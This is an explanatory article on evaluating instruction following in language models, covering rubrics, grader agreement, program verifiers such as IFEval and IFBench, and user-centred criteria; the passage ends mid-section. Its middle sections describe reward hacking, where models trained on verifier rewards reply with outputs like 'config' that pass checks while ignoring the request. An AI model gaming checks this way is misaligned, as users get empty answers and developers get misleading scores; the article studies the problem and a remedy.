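# Evaluating whether language models follow user-centred criteria, and not only instructions a program can check

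## The parts of an instruction-following evaluation

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, follows instructions when it does the task a person sets and meets the conditions that come with it. Developers measure this ability with evaluations, in which they give a model a fixed set of prompts and grade its responses. Many of the best-known evaluations grade only conditions that a short program can check, such as a word limit or a required keyword, because this costs little and gives the same result every time. Users also tend to care about things like whether a recipe works or advice fits their situation. Other researchers try to grade these, mostly by turning them into yes-or-no questions for another language model to answer.

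### The request and its constraints

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for three weeknight dinners that are vegetarian, free of peanuts and cooked within 30 minutes, in a bulleted list of at most 200 words, in a friendly tone. The request is the task itself, which here is to suggest three weeknight dinners. The other six details are constraints, or stated conditions on the response. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) divide prompts this way and score the two parts separately. Response quality is how well the response answers the request, and constraint satisfaction is whether it meets the constraints.

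A response can meet every constraint and still be useless. Suppose the model replies with three bullet points, each of which reads "Toast!" Toast is vegetarian, contains no peanuts and takes three minutes, and the exclamation marks make the tone friendly, so the response arguably meets all six constraints. Yoon and colleagues found a similar real case. They gave a DeepSeek model a request on its own, and three other language models acting as judges rated the answer 9.33 out of 10 on average. When they added the condition that the response contain exactly five numbers, the model returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,", which meets the condition, but its quality rating fell to 2.00.

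Bayes' rule gives a compact way to write the relation between the two halves. With x for the request, c for the constraints and y for the response, Yoon and colleagues start from

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) · p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The denominator does not depend on the response, so the best response is the one with the largest product on top. The first factor is high when the response meets the constraints. The second is high when the response would be a likely answer to the request alone, and a check on constraints leaves it out entirely. (Likelihood is only a rough stand-in for quality. Yoon and colleagues found that when they rewarded a model for it directly, the model drifted towards repeated phrases, which are very predictable text.)

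### Prompt, response, criteria, grader, combining rule

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, breaks a simple evaluation into a prompt, a response and grading logic. For instruction following, it helps to split the grading logic into criteria, a grader and a rule for combining the grader's verdicts.

A criterion is one question about the response, usually with a yes-or-no answer, such as "Is every dish vegetarian?" The criteria for a response make up its rubric, which some papers call a checklist. The grader answers the questions, and the combining rule turns the answers into a score. The choice of rule can change the score a good deal. If a response meets five of the six dinner constraints, a plain average gives it 83%, while a rule that requires every criterion to pass gives it 0%. Neither rule distinguishes a response whose only failure is running to 210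 words from one whose only failure is putting peanuts in the noodles. To separate them, an evaluator needs weights, or a hybrid rule in which some criteria must pass and the rest add to the score.

There are three kinds of grader:

- A program, or verifier, decides from the text alone. It is fast and cheap and never changes its verdict, but it is brittle: one that looks for lines starting with an asterisk will fail a perfectly good list that uses dashes.
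- A person comes closest to the judgement of a real user, and developers check the other graders against people for that reason. People are slow and expensive.
- A model judge is a language model that grades another model's response. It can read for meaning, and do so thousands of times over. Its verdicts can change from one run to the next, though. Zhou and Shbita (2026), in *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*, describe scores on one benchmark that moved by up to 2% when the same judge graded the same responses again.

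Evaluators often combine programs and model judges. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), programs check formatting, vocabulary and syntax, and a model judge checks constraints on meaning and on business or legal content, one constraint at a time. The programs return a fraction between 0 and 1, and the judge returns a score from 1 to 10.

### Sorting the dinner constraints

| Constraint | Who can grade it | Why |
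|---|---|---|
| Bulleted list | Program | Bullets are marks at the start of a line |
| At most 200 words | Program | Counting is enough |
| Vegetarian | Judgement | Worcestershire sauce often contains anchovies |
| Free of peanuts | Judgement | A search for "peanut" misses satay sauce and trips over "peanut-free" |
| Cooked within 30 minutes | Judgement | A program can find "25 minutes" in the text but cannot tell whether dried chickpeas would be soft by then |
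| Friendly tone | Judgement | There is no fixed standard of friendliness |

Zhou and Shbita divide the work in much the same way, using programs for decidable properties such as format and model judges for more subjective ones. But only one of the four judgement rows, tone, is subjective, in that two careful graders can disagree about it without either being wrong. Whether a dish contains peanuts has a right answer, though a grader needs to know about food to find it. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) gave "write with a funny tone" as an example of an instruction with no clear standard, and left such instructions out of IFEval, their benchmark of program-checkable constraints.

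The user also has an unstated requirement. These are weeknight dinners, so the ingredients should be ones that an ordinary supermarket sells. A response built around fresh curry leaves and black garlic could meet all six constraints and still be no help on a weeknight. This requirement adds a seventh criterion to the rubric, and checking it also takes judgement. Developers increasingly expect models to handle such cases. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, OpenAI says it wants its models to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation.

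### What "user-centred" means

A criterion is user-centred if it comes from what users need or ask for. The supermarket criterion is user-centred because the user needs it, and the peanut criterion because the user asked for it. The word limit is too, so a user-centred criterion can still be easy for a program to check. The condition about exactly five numbers is not user-centred, because the benchmark's makers added it to someone's question so that a program could verify it, and the person who wanted the answer probably wouldn't care about it.

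Researchers also use the phrase more loosely. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, count user preferences and perceived usefulness among user-centred criteria, and they point out that preferences do not always match correctness or quality. The dinner example shows why it helps to separate what users like from what they need. The user might be delighted with a recipe for noodles in satay sauce, not knowing that the sauce contains peanuts. A preference rating would count the recipe as a success even though it fails the peanut criterion, which is the result that matters if the user has an allergy.

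There is some evidence that the gap exists outside invented examples. *LLM-Driven Usefulness Judgment for Web Search Evaluation* (2025) tests whether a language model judges the usefulness of search results better when it knows how satisfied the searchers were. Satisfaction alone did not reliably predict usefulness. The paper's explanation is that satisfaction mostly reflects how the whole task went, so it carries little information about any single query. Adding satisfaction to one of the judging methods, TRUE, did help, raising the rank correlation with usefulness by about 0.06 on average.

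It is also hard to tell whether users like a response without asking them. Saito and colleagues took 107 ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the responses that dissatisfied them, and tried to detect that dissatisfaction from what the users typed. Their best method scored about 33% on the area under the precision–recall curve. Random guessing would score about 17.8%, the share of user messages that followed a response marked as dissatisfying. The best score is still far from good enough for an evaluator to judge satisfaction from a transcript alone. By contrast, people can write a user's need down as a question and debate it before grading starts, although deciding what the user needs is itself a judgement.

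### Raw agreement and kappa

Because so many of these criteria take judgement, an evaluator has to ask whether another grader would have given the same verdicts. This is called agreement, and it differs from repeatability, which is whether the same grader gives the same verdict when asked again. The simplest measure of agreement is raw agreement, the share of criteria on which two graders give the same verdict.

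Suppose two graders mark 100 criteria. Each marks 90 as met, and they give the same verdict on 90:

| | Grader B: met | Grader B: not met |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader A: met** | 85 | 5 |
| **Grader A: not met** | 5 | 5 |

Raw agreement is 90%, which sounds excellent. But two graders who never read the responses, and simply said "met" at random nine times out of ten, would both say "met" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the criteria and both say "not met" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. They would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts this chance agreement:

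κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here the graders' agreement was 8 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 18. If each grader had marked only 50 criteria as met, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 90% raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

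In the table, at least one grader found a failure in 15 criteria, but both found it in only 5 of those, or a third. This low agreement is a problem because an evaluation exists largely to find failures.

This matters because most criteria in instruction-following tests are met. In *MCJudgeBench*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) had people label 653 constraints as "yes", "partial" or "no", and 555 of the labels were "yes". A judge that always answered "yes" would therefore match 85% of the labels. Lee and colleagues deliberately used a small model to write the responses, because stronger models would have produced more uniformly good ones. The imbalance would probably be worse with a frontier model.

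Failures are also harder for people to judge. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) labels 74.6% of its constraints as followed. Human graders had an F1 score of 0.92 on followed constraints and 0.74 on violated ones. F1 combines the share of a grader's labels that were correct with the share of true cases the grader found.

Raw agreement and kappa track each other poorly in published results. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark of Brazilian university entrance questions, two people and a model judge graded 200 yes-or-no rubric items. In *Autorubric* (2026), two model judges graded reports by AI research systems on the same rubric criteria, each giving 2,793 verdicts. The last column is calculated from the other two by rearranging the formula for kappa.

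| Graders | Raw agreement | Kappa | Chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two graders above | 90% | 0.44 | 82% |
| Two people, *BLUEX v2* | 94.5% | 0.82 | about 69% |
| First person and model judge, *BLUEX v2* | 89.5% | 0.69 | about 66% |
| Two model judges, *Autorubric* | 78.5% | 0.53 | about 54% |

The *Autorubric* judges disagreed more than twice as often as the graders in the dinner-sized example, but their kappa is higher because much less agreement was expected by chance.

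Kappa is also known to fall sharply in some cases where nearly every verdict is the same. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials on several features, including whether each trial had randomised individuals or whole communities. Nearly every answer to this question was "individuals", and one evaluator gave it for all 57 trials. Observed agreement was 84.2%, but kappa was 0.042, with a confidence interval from −1 to 1. Zec and colleagues recommend the statistician Kilem Gwet's coefficient, AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and was 0.881 on the same data.

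For the 100 criteria above, chance agreement under AC1 is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, which gives a coefficient of 0.88. PABAK, another alternative, fixes chance agreement at 0.5 and gives 0.80. The same verdicts therefore yield 0.44, 0.80 or 0.88, depending on the formula.

Relying on AC1 alone is risky for grading responses, although Zec and colleagues suggest it might always be the right choice. If grader B is replaced with one who marks every criterion as met, raw agreement is still 90%, PABAK is still 0.80, and AC1 rises slightly to 0.89. Kappa falls to exactly 0, so it is the only one of the four numbers that would reveal a grader who has stopped reading. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites Vach and Gerke's related warning that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model and does not repair the same estimate. It is safest to publish kappa together with raw agreement and the share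 of criteria each grader marked as met. A low kappa can mean either careless graders or very few failures to disagree about, and the other figures let the reader see which is more likely.

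## What automatic verifiers check and what they miss

The best-known benchmark that relies only on verifiers is IFEval, which Zhou and colleagues released in November 2023. They chose 25 types of constraint and wrote a short program to check each one. Most of these programs do little more than count or search. Each type of constraint is a template with blanks to fill in. Examples include staying within a word limit, mentioning or avoiding certain keywords, writing only in capital letters, using no commas, putting the output in JSON (a data format that other software can read), and ending with an exact phrase.

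Zhou and colleagues built the prompts by adding one to three randomly chosen constraints to a simple request. Such constraints can contradict each other, as when a prompt requires five paragraphs in under 20 words, so they used a language model to find and remove illogical prompts. They then had a model reword the remaining prompts for variety, and checked and edited the results by hand. This left 541 prompts.

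One of their examples is a question about who built the first artificial ice rink, to be answered with a name, a location and a year in fewer than 487 words. The sample response is a single line giving John Gamgee, London and 1876. The program checks only the word count, so it would also pass a short answer with the wrong name, location and year.

### Four scores for the same responses

A program can misjudge even a mechanical constraint. Suppose a prompt requires an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake", and the model puts everything after "P.S." in bold. Chatbots usually mark bold text with asterisks, so a program that searches for the exact phrase won't find it. Zhou and colleagues concede that a program can completely verify very few instructions, so they report two versions of each score.

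Strict scoring runs the program on the response exactly as the model wrote it. Loose scoring also runs it on versions with the asterisks, the first line (often something like "Sure, here it is:"), the last line, or any combination of these removed. That makes eight versions, including the original, and the response passes if any of them does. As a result, loose scoring passes some responses that break the instruction. For example, a 210-word response will pass a 200-word limit if its first line has at least ten words.

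There are also two ways to count. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual constraints that the model meets, since IFEval calls each constraint an instruction. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts on which it meets all of them. If a model gets three prompts with one, two and three constraints, and misses a single constraint in the last, its instruction-level accuracy is 5/6, or 83%, and its prompt-level accuracy is 2/3, or 67%. These were the results for the two models that Zhou and colleagues tested in 2023:

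| | Prompt-level, strict | Prompt-level, loose | Instruction-level, strict | Instruction-level, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.89% | 79.30% | 83.57% | 85.37% |
| PaLM 2 Small | 43.07% | 46.95% | 55.76% | 59.11% |

GPT-4's score varies by more than eight points depending on the column, so an IFEval score means little unless its publisher names the version.

### IFBench

By 2025 many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, including some very small models with only two billion parameters. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) argued that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 templates instead of learning to follow constraints in general. Developers had made overfitting easy. The Nemotron-4 340B team, for instance, reported generating training data from IFEval's own list of constraints.

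Pyatkin and colleagues therefore made IFBench, which has 58 new constraint types and 300 prompts. They collected some constraints from people who use language models and wrote others to cover basic skills such as counting and copying. One constraint requires two statements for every question, another requires every standard punctuation mark, including the interrobang (?!), and a third requires every Nth word to be in French. The prompts combine these constraints with requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and people checked that each constraint suited its request. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two of the leading models at the time, scored below 50%.

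Some of that gap comes from difficulty. Pyatkin and colleagues looked for challenging constraints, so a model could do worse on IFBench without having overfitted. Their training experiments are better evidence of overfitting. In one, they trained a model on IFEval's constraint types but with different ranges, such as a limit of 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test. It consistently scored lower than models whose training had included the test's range. If the model had learned to count sentences, the change of range should have mattered much less.

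IFBench covers a broader range of constraints that programs can check, but not necessarily a broader range of what users want. Pyatkin and colleagues kept only constraints that they could easily pair with a Python function. They acknowledge that many constraints real users set cannot be easily verified, and that their own can seem contrived as a result.

### How often the programs are right

Verifiers still have the advantages of being cheap, perfectly repeatable and easy to inspect, since anyone can read the code to find out why a response failed. They also seem to be accurate, at least on the property they are built to check.

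The best evidence for this comes from *CAPITU* (Bonás, Malaquias Junior and colleagues, 2026), a Brazilian Portuguese benchmark with 59 constraint types and requests about classic novels. One annotator judged 100 constraints in responses from six models without seeing the programs' verdicts, which were 53 passes and 47 failures. The annotator agreed with the programs in 92 cases, a kappa of about 0.84.

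In all eight disagreements, the program failed a response that the annotator passed. Five came from a program that required a minimum number of bullet points that the prompt never mentioned. In two more, the program treated "nos", a contraction meaning "in the", as the pronoun meaning "us". The last response used a connective missing from the program's word list. Bonás and colleagues estimate that fixing these problems would raise most models' strict accuracy by one or two percentage points.

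So CAPITU's scores are, if anything, slightly too low. That is reassuring for someone comparing models, but less so for a developer reading the failures to see what to fix, because 8 of the 47 (17%) were wrongly marked as failures. None of the 53 sampled passes was wrong, but that doesn't rule out false passes. If 5% of passes were wrong, a sample of that size would still contain none about one time in 15.

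The larger limitation is that the annotator and the program both checked only whether the response met the constraint. The audit is good evidence that the programs count correctly, but it didn't test whether what they count matters. One CAPITU constraint requires words ending in *-inho*, the usual Portuguese diminutive, and its program accepts any word with that ending, including *vinho* ("wine"). Bonás and colleagues chose this rule to keep the checks simple and reproducible, and for the same reason left out constraints such as "use formal register" and "avoid clichés". They also point out that a model asked for an 80-word summary of the novel *Dom Casmurro* could write *resumo* ("summary") 80 times and get full marks.

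### The score for printing "AAA"

Zhou and Shbita scored a hypothetical model that answers every prompt with "AAA", and it got 17.55 on IFEval. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a score of 19.72 on a public leaderboard.

"AAA" contains no commas or forbidden keywords and is well under 487 words. It passes mainly constraints on form, such as length and letter frequency, and fails the ones that depend on content.

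IFEval's scale effectively starts at about 17 out of 100, because a response can score that much without any content. GPT-2 scores close to "AAA", which is roughly what one would expect, since OpenAI never trained it to follow instructions. Current models score above 90, so the benchmark still clearly separates them from "AAA".

Zhou and Shbita complain more broadly that developers cannot tell from a single score what went wrong. They compared six instruction-following benchmarks and found that none gave diagnostic feedback. They rated only IFEval as objective and reproducible, and the three benchmarks with natural-sounding instructions relied entirely on model judges. Scores on ComplexBench, which mixes programs and model judges, shifted by 2–4% between its English and Chinese versions.

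Zhou and Shbita illustrate what a more informative evaluation might look like with a task in which a model turns a written description into a diagram in Mermaid, a simple language for drawing charts. A program can check whether the diagram's code is valid, and model judges can separately grade qualities such as logic and completeness. When Zhou and Shbita adjusted the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B's logic score rose from 67.71 to 80.58 and Granite 3.3 8B's from 58.90 to 73.90. Both models' combined scores fell, so a developer who looked only at those would have rejected a change that improved the models' logic.

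### Small changes to the prompt

A model that passes a check on one prompt may fail it on a very similar one. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, tested this by writing nine variants of each IFEval prompt. Three variants reword the prompt, and three add a compatible constraint that is not scored. The other three change the task or the constraint slightly, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". A model gets credit only if it passes the original and all nine variants.

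Zhou and Shbita overstate how sensitive models are to wording when they cite a drop in scores of up to 61.8% as the effect of reordering or rephrasing prompts. That figure is the relative drop for Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model, which fell from 58.0 to 22.2. GPT-5 fell by 18.3%, from 95.9 to 78.4. Dong and colleagues also found that most models cope well with rewording alone. GPT-5 scored 90.4 when it had to pass only the original and the three reworded prompts, compared with 86.5 for prompts with added constraints and 88.7 for those with changed constraints.

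The scoring rule also accounts for part of the drop. Requiring a model to pass all ten prompts lowers its score even if none of the variants is harder than the original. A model that passed each prompt independently 95.9% of the time would pass all ten only 66% of the time, which is lower than GPT-5's score.

In a pilot test with Qwen3-8B, Dong and colleagues varied only the word limit, and a change as small as "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many responses fail. The verifiers worked well in this study and detected the failures, so the result is a reason to test models on more prompts rather than to doubt programs as graders.

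### Passing the check without answering

Dong and colleagues note that neither their benchmark nor IFEval grades how well responses carry out the task. Yoon and colleagues graded this, and their results are the strongest evidence against relying on verifiers alone.

Yoon and colleagues gave frontier models the requests from IFBench twice, once with the constraint and once without. Three model judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated how well each response answered the request from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged the ratings. Every model did well on the requests alone. Adding the constraint lowered quality, and the drops were largest for the models that met the most constraints. DeepSeek V4 Pro's reply of "No. 0 1 2 3 4," is an extreme case. It would count as a success on Artificial Analysis, a widely used site that compares AI models, because the site measures instruction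 following using only IFBench's constraint scores.

Yoon and colleagues suspected that training was part of the cause. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes many responses, a program scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. A verifier written for a benchmark can provide these scores without changes. If it doesn't check whether a response answers the request, training doesn't reward the model for answering. The model can then get better at earning the reward but worse at what the reward was supposed to measure, which researchers call reward hacking.

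The theory can be checked with the OLMo 3 models, because their developers published copies from different stages of training. Yoon and colleagues compared three pairs of copies, each with one from just after preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two responses, and one from after RLVR. In all three pairs, the later copy met more constraints but gave worse answers. This fits the theory but doesn't prove it, because the RLVR stage also included other kinds of task.

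So they ran the training themselves, on two sizes of Qwen3, each with and without step-by-step reasoning, and on an 8-billion-parameter model called Tülu 3. The training data had about 95,000 prompts with one to five constraints each, and the reward was the fraction of constraints met. On average, constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98 to 44.93, while response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. (For these experiments GPT-5.6 Sol was the only judge.)

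In one example, Qwen3 had to explain a piece of Python code without using any word more than five times. Before training, it wrote a decent short explanation. After training, its entire response was "config", which passes the check just as the explanation did.

Other groups have seen the same thing. Pyatkin and colleagues trained a model that, when asked to work out the most profitable price for a flower shop's plants, kept repeating the required keywords in bold. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain, a set of constraints that Pyatkin and colleagues had released for training. By step 180, the reward had reached its maximum and the median response had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5. By step 390, the median was 18 words. The model's IFBench score rose from 27.0% to 43.0%, but its scores fell slightly on two benchmarks that also grade content.

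### Putting the request back into the reward

Yoon and colleagues use the Bayes' rule decomposition from the previous section to explain the problem. The verifier's reward stands in for the first factor, which concerns the constraints, but not for the second, p(y | x), which is the likelihood of the response y given the request x alone. Training can therefore lower p(y | x) without penalty.

They estimate the missing factor with the model as it was before the training. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far. Averaging the logarithms of these probabilities over a response of |y| tokens gives

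ℓ(y) = (1/|y|) · Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎)

where π is the earlier model and yₜ is the token at position t. For the smaller Qwen3 without reasoning, ordinary RLVR lowered ℓ from −1.50 to −5.91. The earlier model had given a typical token in its own answers a probability of about 22%, and it gave a typical token in the new ones about 0.3%.

Adding likelihood to the reward to fix this made quality fall further than it had under the verifier's reward alone. It produced the repeated phrases mentioned earlier, and the average response grew from 485 tokens to 1,677.

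Yoon and colleagues' method, CALIF, rewards likelihood only within a range. Before training starts, the model answers each prompt twice, once with the constraints and once without. Both answers are then scored with the formula above, given the request alone. The score of the constrained answer, ℓ₀, is the bottom of the range, and the score of the unconstrained one, ℓ₁, is the top. During training, the reward for a new response depends on where it falls:

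| Likelihood of the response | Reward | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Below ℓ₀ | Fraction of constraints met | It may answer the request less well than the model did before training |
| From ℓ₀ to ℓ₁ | The same, plus 0.1 if it meets at least one constraint | It is about as plausible an answer as the model used to give |
| Above ℓ₁ | 0 | It may be predictable filler |

A response that meets all its constraints therefore earns 1.0, 1.1 or 0. Occasionally ℓ₀ is higher than ℓ₁, in which case there is no bonus and only responses above ℓ₁ lose their reward. Even a bonus of 0.1 matters, because the training method compares each response with others to the same prompt. When several meet every constraint, the bonus decides which one the model learns from.

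Averaged over the five models, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction from 26.98 to 34.64 and left quality almost unchanged, at 4.59. It also beat the untrained models on 40 of 45 measures from three benchmarks that use rubrics, including AdvancedIF, whose rubrics experts write. Ordinary RLVR managed 14 of 45. The results for the smaller Qwen3 without reasoning show what each part of the method does:

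| Training reward | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 22.22 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Verifier only | 41.44 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Verifier plus likelihood | 36.78 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.00 | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.67 | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | 550 |

Without the lower limit, the model goes back to terse answers that pass the check, and without the upper one, it starts to ramble.

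CALIF achieves this improvement but keeps only about 43% of the average gain in constraint satisfaction that ordinary RLVR delivers. A developer who cares mainly about leaderboard position might not accept that tradeoff. Its standard for a good answer is also limited to what the model could already do. The method protects the quality of the old answers but cannot identify better ones, so a mediocre model will probably stay mediocre.

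The alternative is to grade the answer itself. Pyatkin and colleagues added a second model, trained to predict which responses people prefer, and gave a bonus to responses that it rated highly. Their Tülu model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, had fallen from 33.5 to 21.3, and the bonus brought it back to 31.6. But the model's IFBench score was only 30, compared with 44.6 for the version trained on verifiers alone. Yoon and colleagues tried using a model judge's ratings as the bonus. This generally produced higher quality ratings than CALIF, which isn't surprising because the reward and the test used the same judging instructions, but CALIF did better on most of the other measures.

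Goldstein and colleagues put criteria about content into the reward, so that a response that meets every formatting constraint but says nothing about the topic gets almost no reward. Answers did not collapse in length under this reward, even with prompts in the same style as IFTrain's but on different topics. The gains on outside benchmarks were tiny (0.9 points on AdvancedIF and 0.3 on ComplexBench), so the evidence that this approach prevents damage is much better than the evidence that it improves models in general.

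### Are the judges or the constraints to blame?

Yoon and colleagues use model judges to score quality and report no comparison with human ratings. They instruct the judges to consider depth and creativity, so a short answer will tend to lose marks even when the constraint calls for brevity and the user would be happy with it. The instructions also mention conformity to the constraints, which the score is supposed to leave out.

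The judges are unlikely to explain the whole effect, though. Goldstein and colleagues found the collapse in length by counting words, and the fall in likelihood was calculated without a judge. The worst failures are also obvious without a rating scale, such as giving "config" as the explanation of a piece of code.

More seriously, some of the constraints may make a good answer impossible. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a one-sentence summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet. They checked IFBench by hand to remove prompts where a model could satisfy either the request or the constraint but not both. That check doesn't remove combinations that can be satisfied but make every answer worse, such as a tiramisu recipe that can't use any word twice, another of their examples.

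This weakens the comparison of responses with and without constraints. If a constraint rules out the best responses, quality will fall even for a perfect model. The pattern across models is also weaker evidence than it seems. A model that doesn't follow an awkward constraint can give its usual good answer, while one that follows it has to give a worse one, so the models that follow constraints most often would show the largest drops even if they were doing everything right.

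This objection mostly doesn't apply to the training experiments, because the constraints are the same before and after training. Yoon and colleagues looked separately at prompts where the model passed the check both before and after. Quality still fell by 1.26 points on average under ordinary RLVR, and rose by 0.01 under CALIF. The constraints can't explain that drop, since the same model had already met them with better answers. In the code explanation example, which is one of these cases, the judge gave the original response 7 out of 10 and "config" 1.

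Constraints can lower performance even when they don't rule out a good answer. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) describes an experiment that starts with a correct response, finds a property it already has, and adds that property to the prompt as a constraint. Although the original response would meet the new constraint, performance dropped substantially in mathematics, question answering and programming, even for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the harm therefore comes from how models react to being given a constraint at all.

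Ordinary constraints may reduce quality much less. On CAPITU, where most constraints are simple ones such as writing 120 to 150 words or including no questions, GPT-5 had a strict accuracy of 98.0% and a coherence score of 99.0%. Bonás and colleagues take the high scores across all models as a sign that constraints do not significantly reduce quality. But they also doubt their judge, GPT-4o-mini, which scored every model between 91% and 99% and may not be able to tell good answers from merely fluent ones. They did not collect answers without the constraints for comparison.

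The with-and-without comparison shows that a response can pass a verifier without answering the request, even when the model answers the same request well without the constraint. In some cases the loss was avoidable. DeepSeek, for example, could have written a proper explanation containing exactly five numbers without much trouble. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the average loss was avoidable. To measure that, someone would need to write the best answer they could under each constraint and have the same judges rate it. The comparison also doesn't show whether a user would mind a broken constraint more than a worse answer. A brilliant answer in broken JSON is worthless if another program has to read it, but the person who wanted an explanation from DeepSeek presumably had no use for five numbers.

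## Where user-centred criteria come from

The makers of IFEval and IFBench needed constraints that suited a program. Researchers who want criteria that suit users have to look elsewhere, and each source tends to lose something:

| Source | What goes in | What comes out | What tends to get lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | Messages people sent to chatbots | The constraints they stated | Whatever they didn't say |
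| User surveys | Conversations, plus the user's purpose | General criteria for each purpose | The details of the particular request |
| Experts, users or models as authors | A prompt, sometimes with sample responses | Criteria for that prompt | Whatever that kind of author overlooks |
| Comments on drafts | Notes that reviewers left | A reusable rubric | Whatever reviewers didn't comment on |

### Requests in real conversations

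The most direct way to find out what users want is to read what they ask for. For *WildIFEval*, Lior, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) took the first message of each conversation in a public collection of a million chatbot conversations, and removed messages that asked for code, contained toxic language or were not in English. A language model then estimated how likely each remaining message was to set constraints on the response, and they kept the top 10%. GPT-4o split each of these messages into a task, any background text and a list of constraints. This produced 7,523 tasks with an average of 3.25 constraints each.

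One user asked for a poem about a puppy who is nervous about adoption but ends up loving his family. GPT-4o extracted three constraints: 16 lines, a mention of the puppy's black spots, and at least two lines of dialogue from the family. None of these covers the story, so a poem in which the puppy never comes to love his family could still get full marks. Another user asked for the first three sentences of each restaurant description in an article, copied word for word. The list of constraints includes the ban on paraphrasing but not the number of sentences.

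Extraction can also change the stated strength of a user's preference. The instructions given to GPT-4o include an example in which someone requests a rap and adds that a catchy chorus "would be cool". The example turns this into a constraint that the song "may" have one, and it isn't clear how a judge should answer a yes-or-no question about something optional.

Lior and colleagues sorted the constraints into eight types. The most common were what to include or avoid and what to focus on. The others were style and tone, persona or role, format, length, general quality and, least common, how to edit a text the user supplied. This order suggests that programs can't check many of the constraints, since deciding whether an article focuses on the economic effects of a policy, for example, takes judgement.

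A constraint's type is only a rough guide to whether a program can check it. One user wanted a story to mention five divisions of women's bodybuilding, which a keyword search can confirm. Another constraint, categorised under length, was that a literature review be "concise and academic", but no program can determine whether a review meets that description.

Seven example tasks from Lior and colleagues contain 20 constraints in total. A program could check about seven of these: a requirement of 16 lines, a 150-word limit, a rule that 75% of the words must change, a layout for the restaurant listings, the ban on paraphrasing (by comparing the response with the article), and two lists of names that must appear. The other 13 include acting as a yoga coach and sounding encouraging. The sample is tiny, and the researchers chose the tasks to show variety, so the true share of constraints a program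 could check could easily be a quarter or a half.

Some constraints need both a model and a program to check them. *AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents, has a category for constraints that a program can check once a model has extracted the relevant text. The puppy poem's dialogue requirement belongs in this category, because a model could find the family's lines and a program could count them.

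The best models in the study met every constraint on about 70% of tasks. They did worst on length and did well on focus. Some of that difference may come from the grading, because a model, DeepSeek-V3, graded everything, and a judge can more easily be lenient about whether a text emphasises teamwork than about whether it has exactly 300 words.

WildIFEval also ranked models in nearly the same order as IFEval, with a rank correlation of 0.9. Its correlation with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, was even higher, at 0.96. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, and almost any test will rank the large ones first in such a mixed group. The correlation with IFEval therefore doesn't show that IFEval, the cheaper test, is enough to choose between two models of similar strength.

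### What filtering does to real constraints

Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, used the same conversations but wanted constraints that they could attach to almost any request. They left out constraints on content, partly because these were harder to extract and partly because they rarely carry over to other tasks. Three model judges then applied three filters to the rest:

- **The constraint must apply widely.** Each judge had to find that it suited at least 70% of 100 random tasks. "Your answer must include a Python function definition" fails.
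- **Models must not meet it by default.** At least 70% of responses written without the constraint had to break it. "Answer in proper English" fails.
- **The judges must agree.** All three had to give the same verdict on at least 70% of the tasks. "Write a creative response" fails.

This left 1,446 constraints, all from real users. But the same filtering would remove the vegetarian, peanut and 30-minute constraints from the earlier dinner request because they concern content, and probably the friendly tone because chatbots are friendly anyway. Only the bulleted list and the word limit would remain, and a program could check both.

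The filters make sense for Canaverde and colleagues' purpose, which was to measure whether models keep following a constraint over a long conversation. They simulated conversations of 50 turns. When the user set one constraint at the start, accuracy fell by 26% on average between the first turn and the last. When the user added constraints one at a time, up to three, it fell by 63%. Still, a benchmark described as using "real constraints" may contain only a selection from which the researchers have removed most of what made each request personal.

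### Asking users about their purpose

Conversation logs show what people typed but not why. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *A User-Centric Multi-Intent Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models*, asked them. In February 2024, 712 people in 23 countries submitted conversations they had had with chatbots and gave the purpose of each. The resulting dataset, User Reported Scenarios, has 1,846 cases in English and Chinese. Wang and colleagues assigned five criteria to each purpose:

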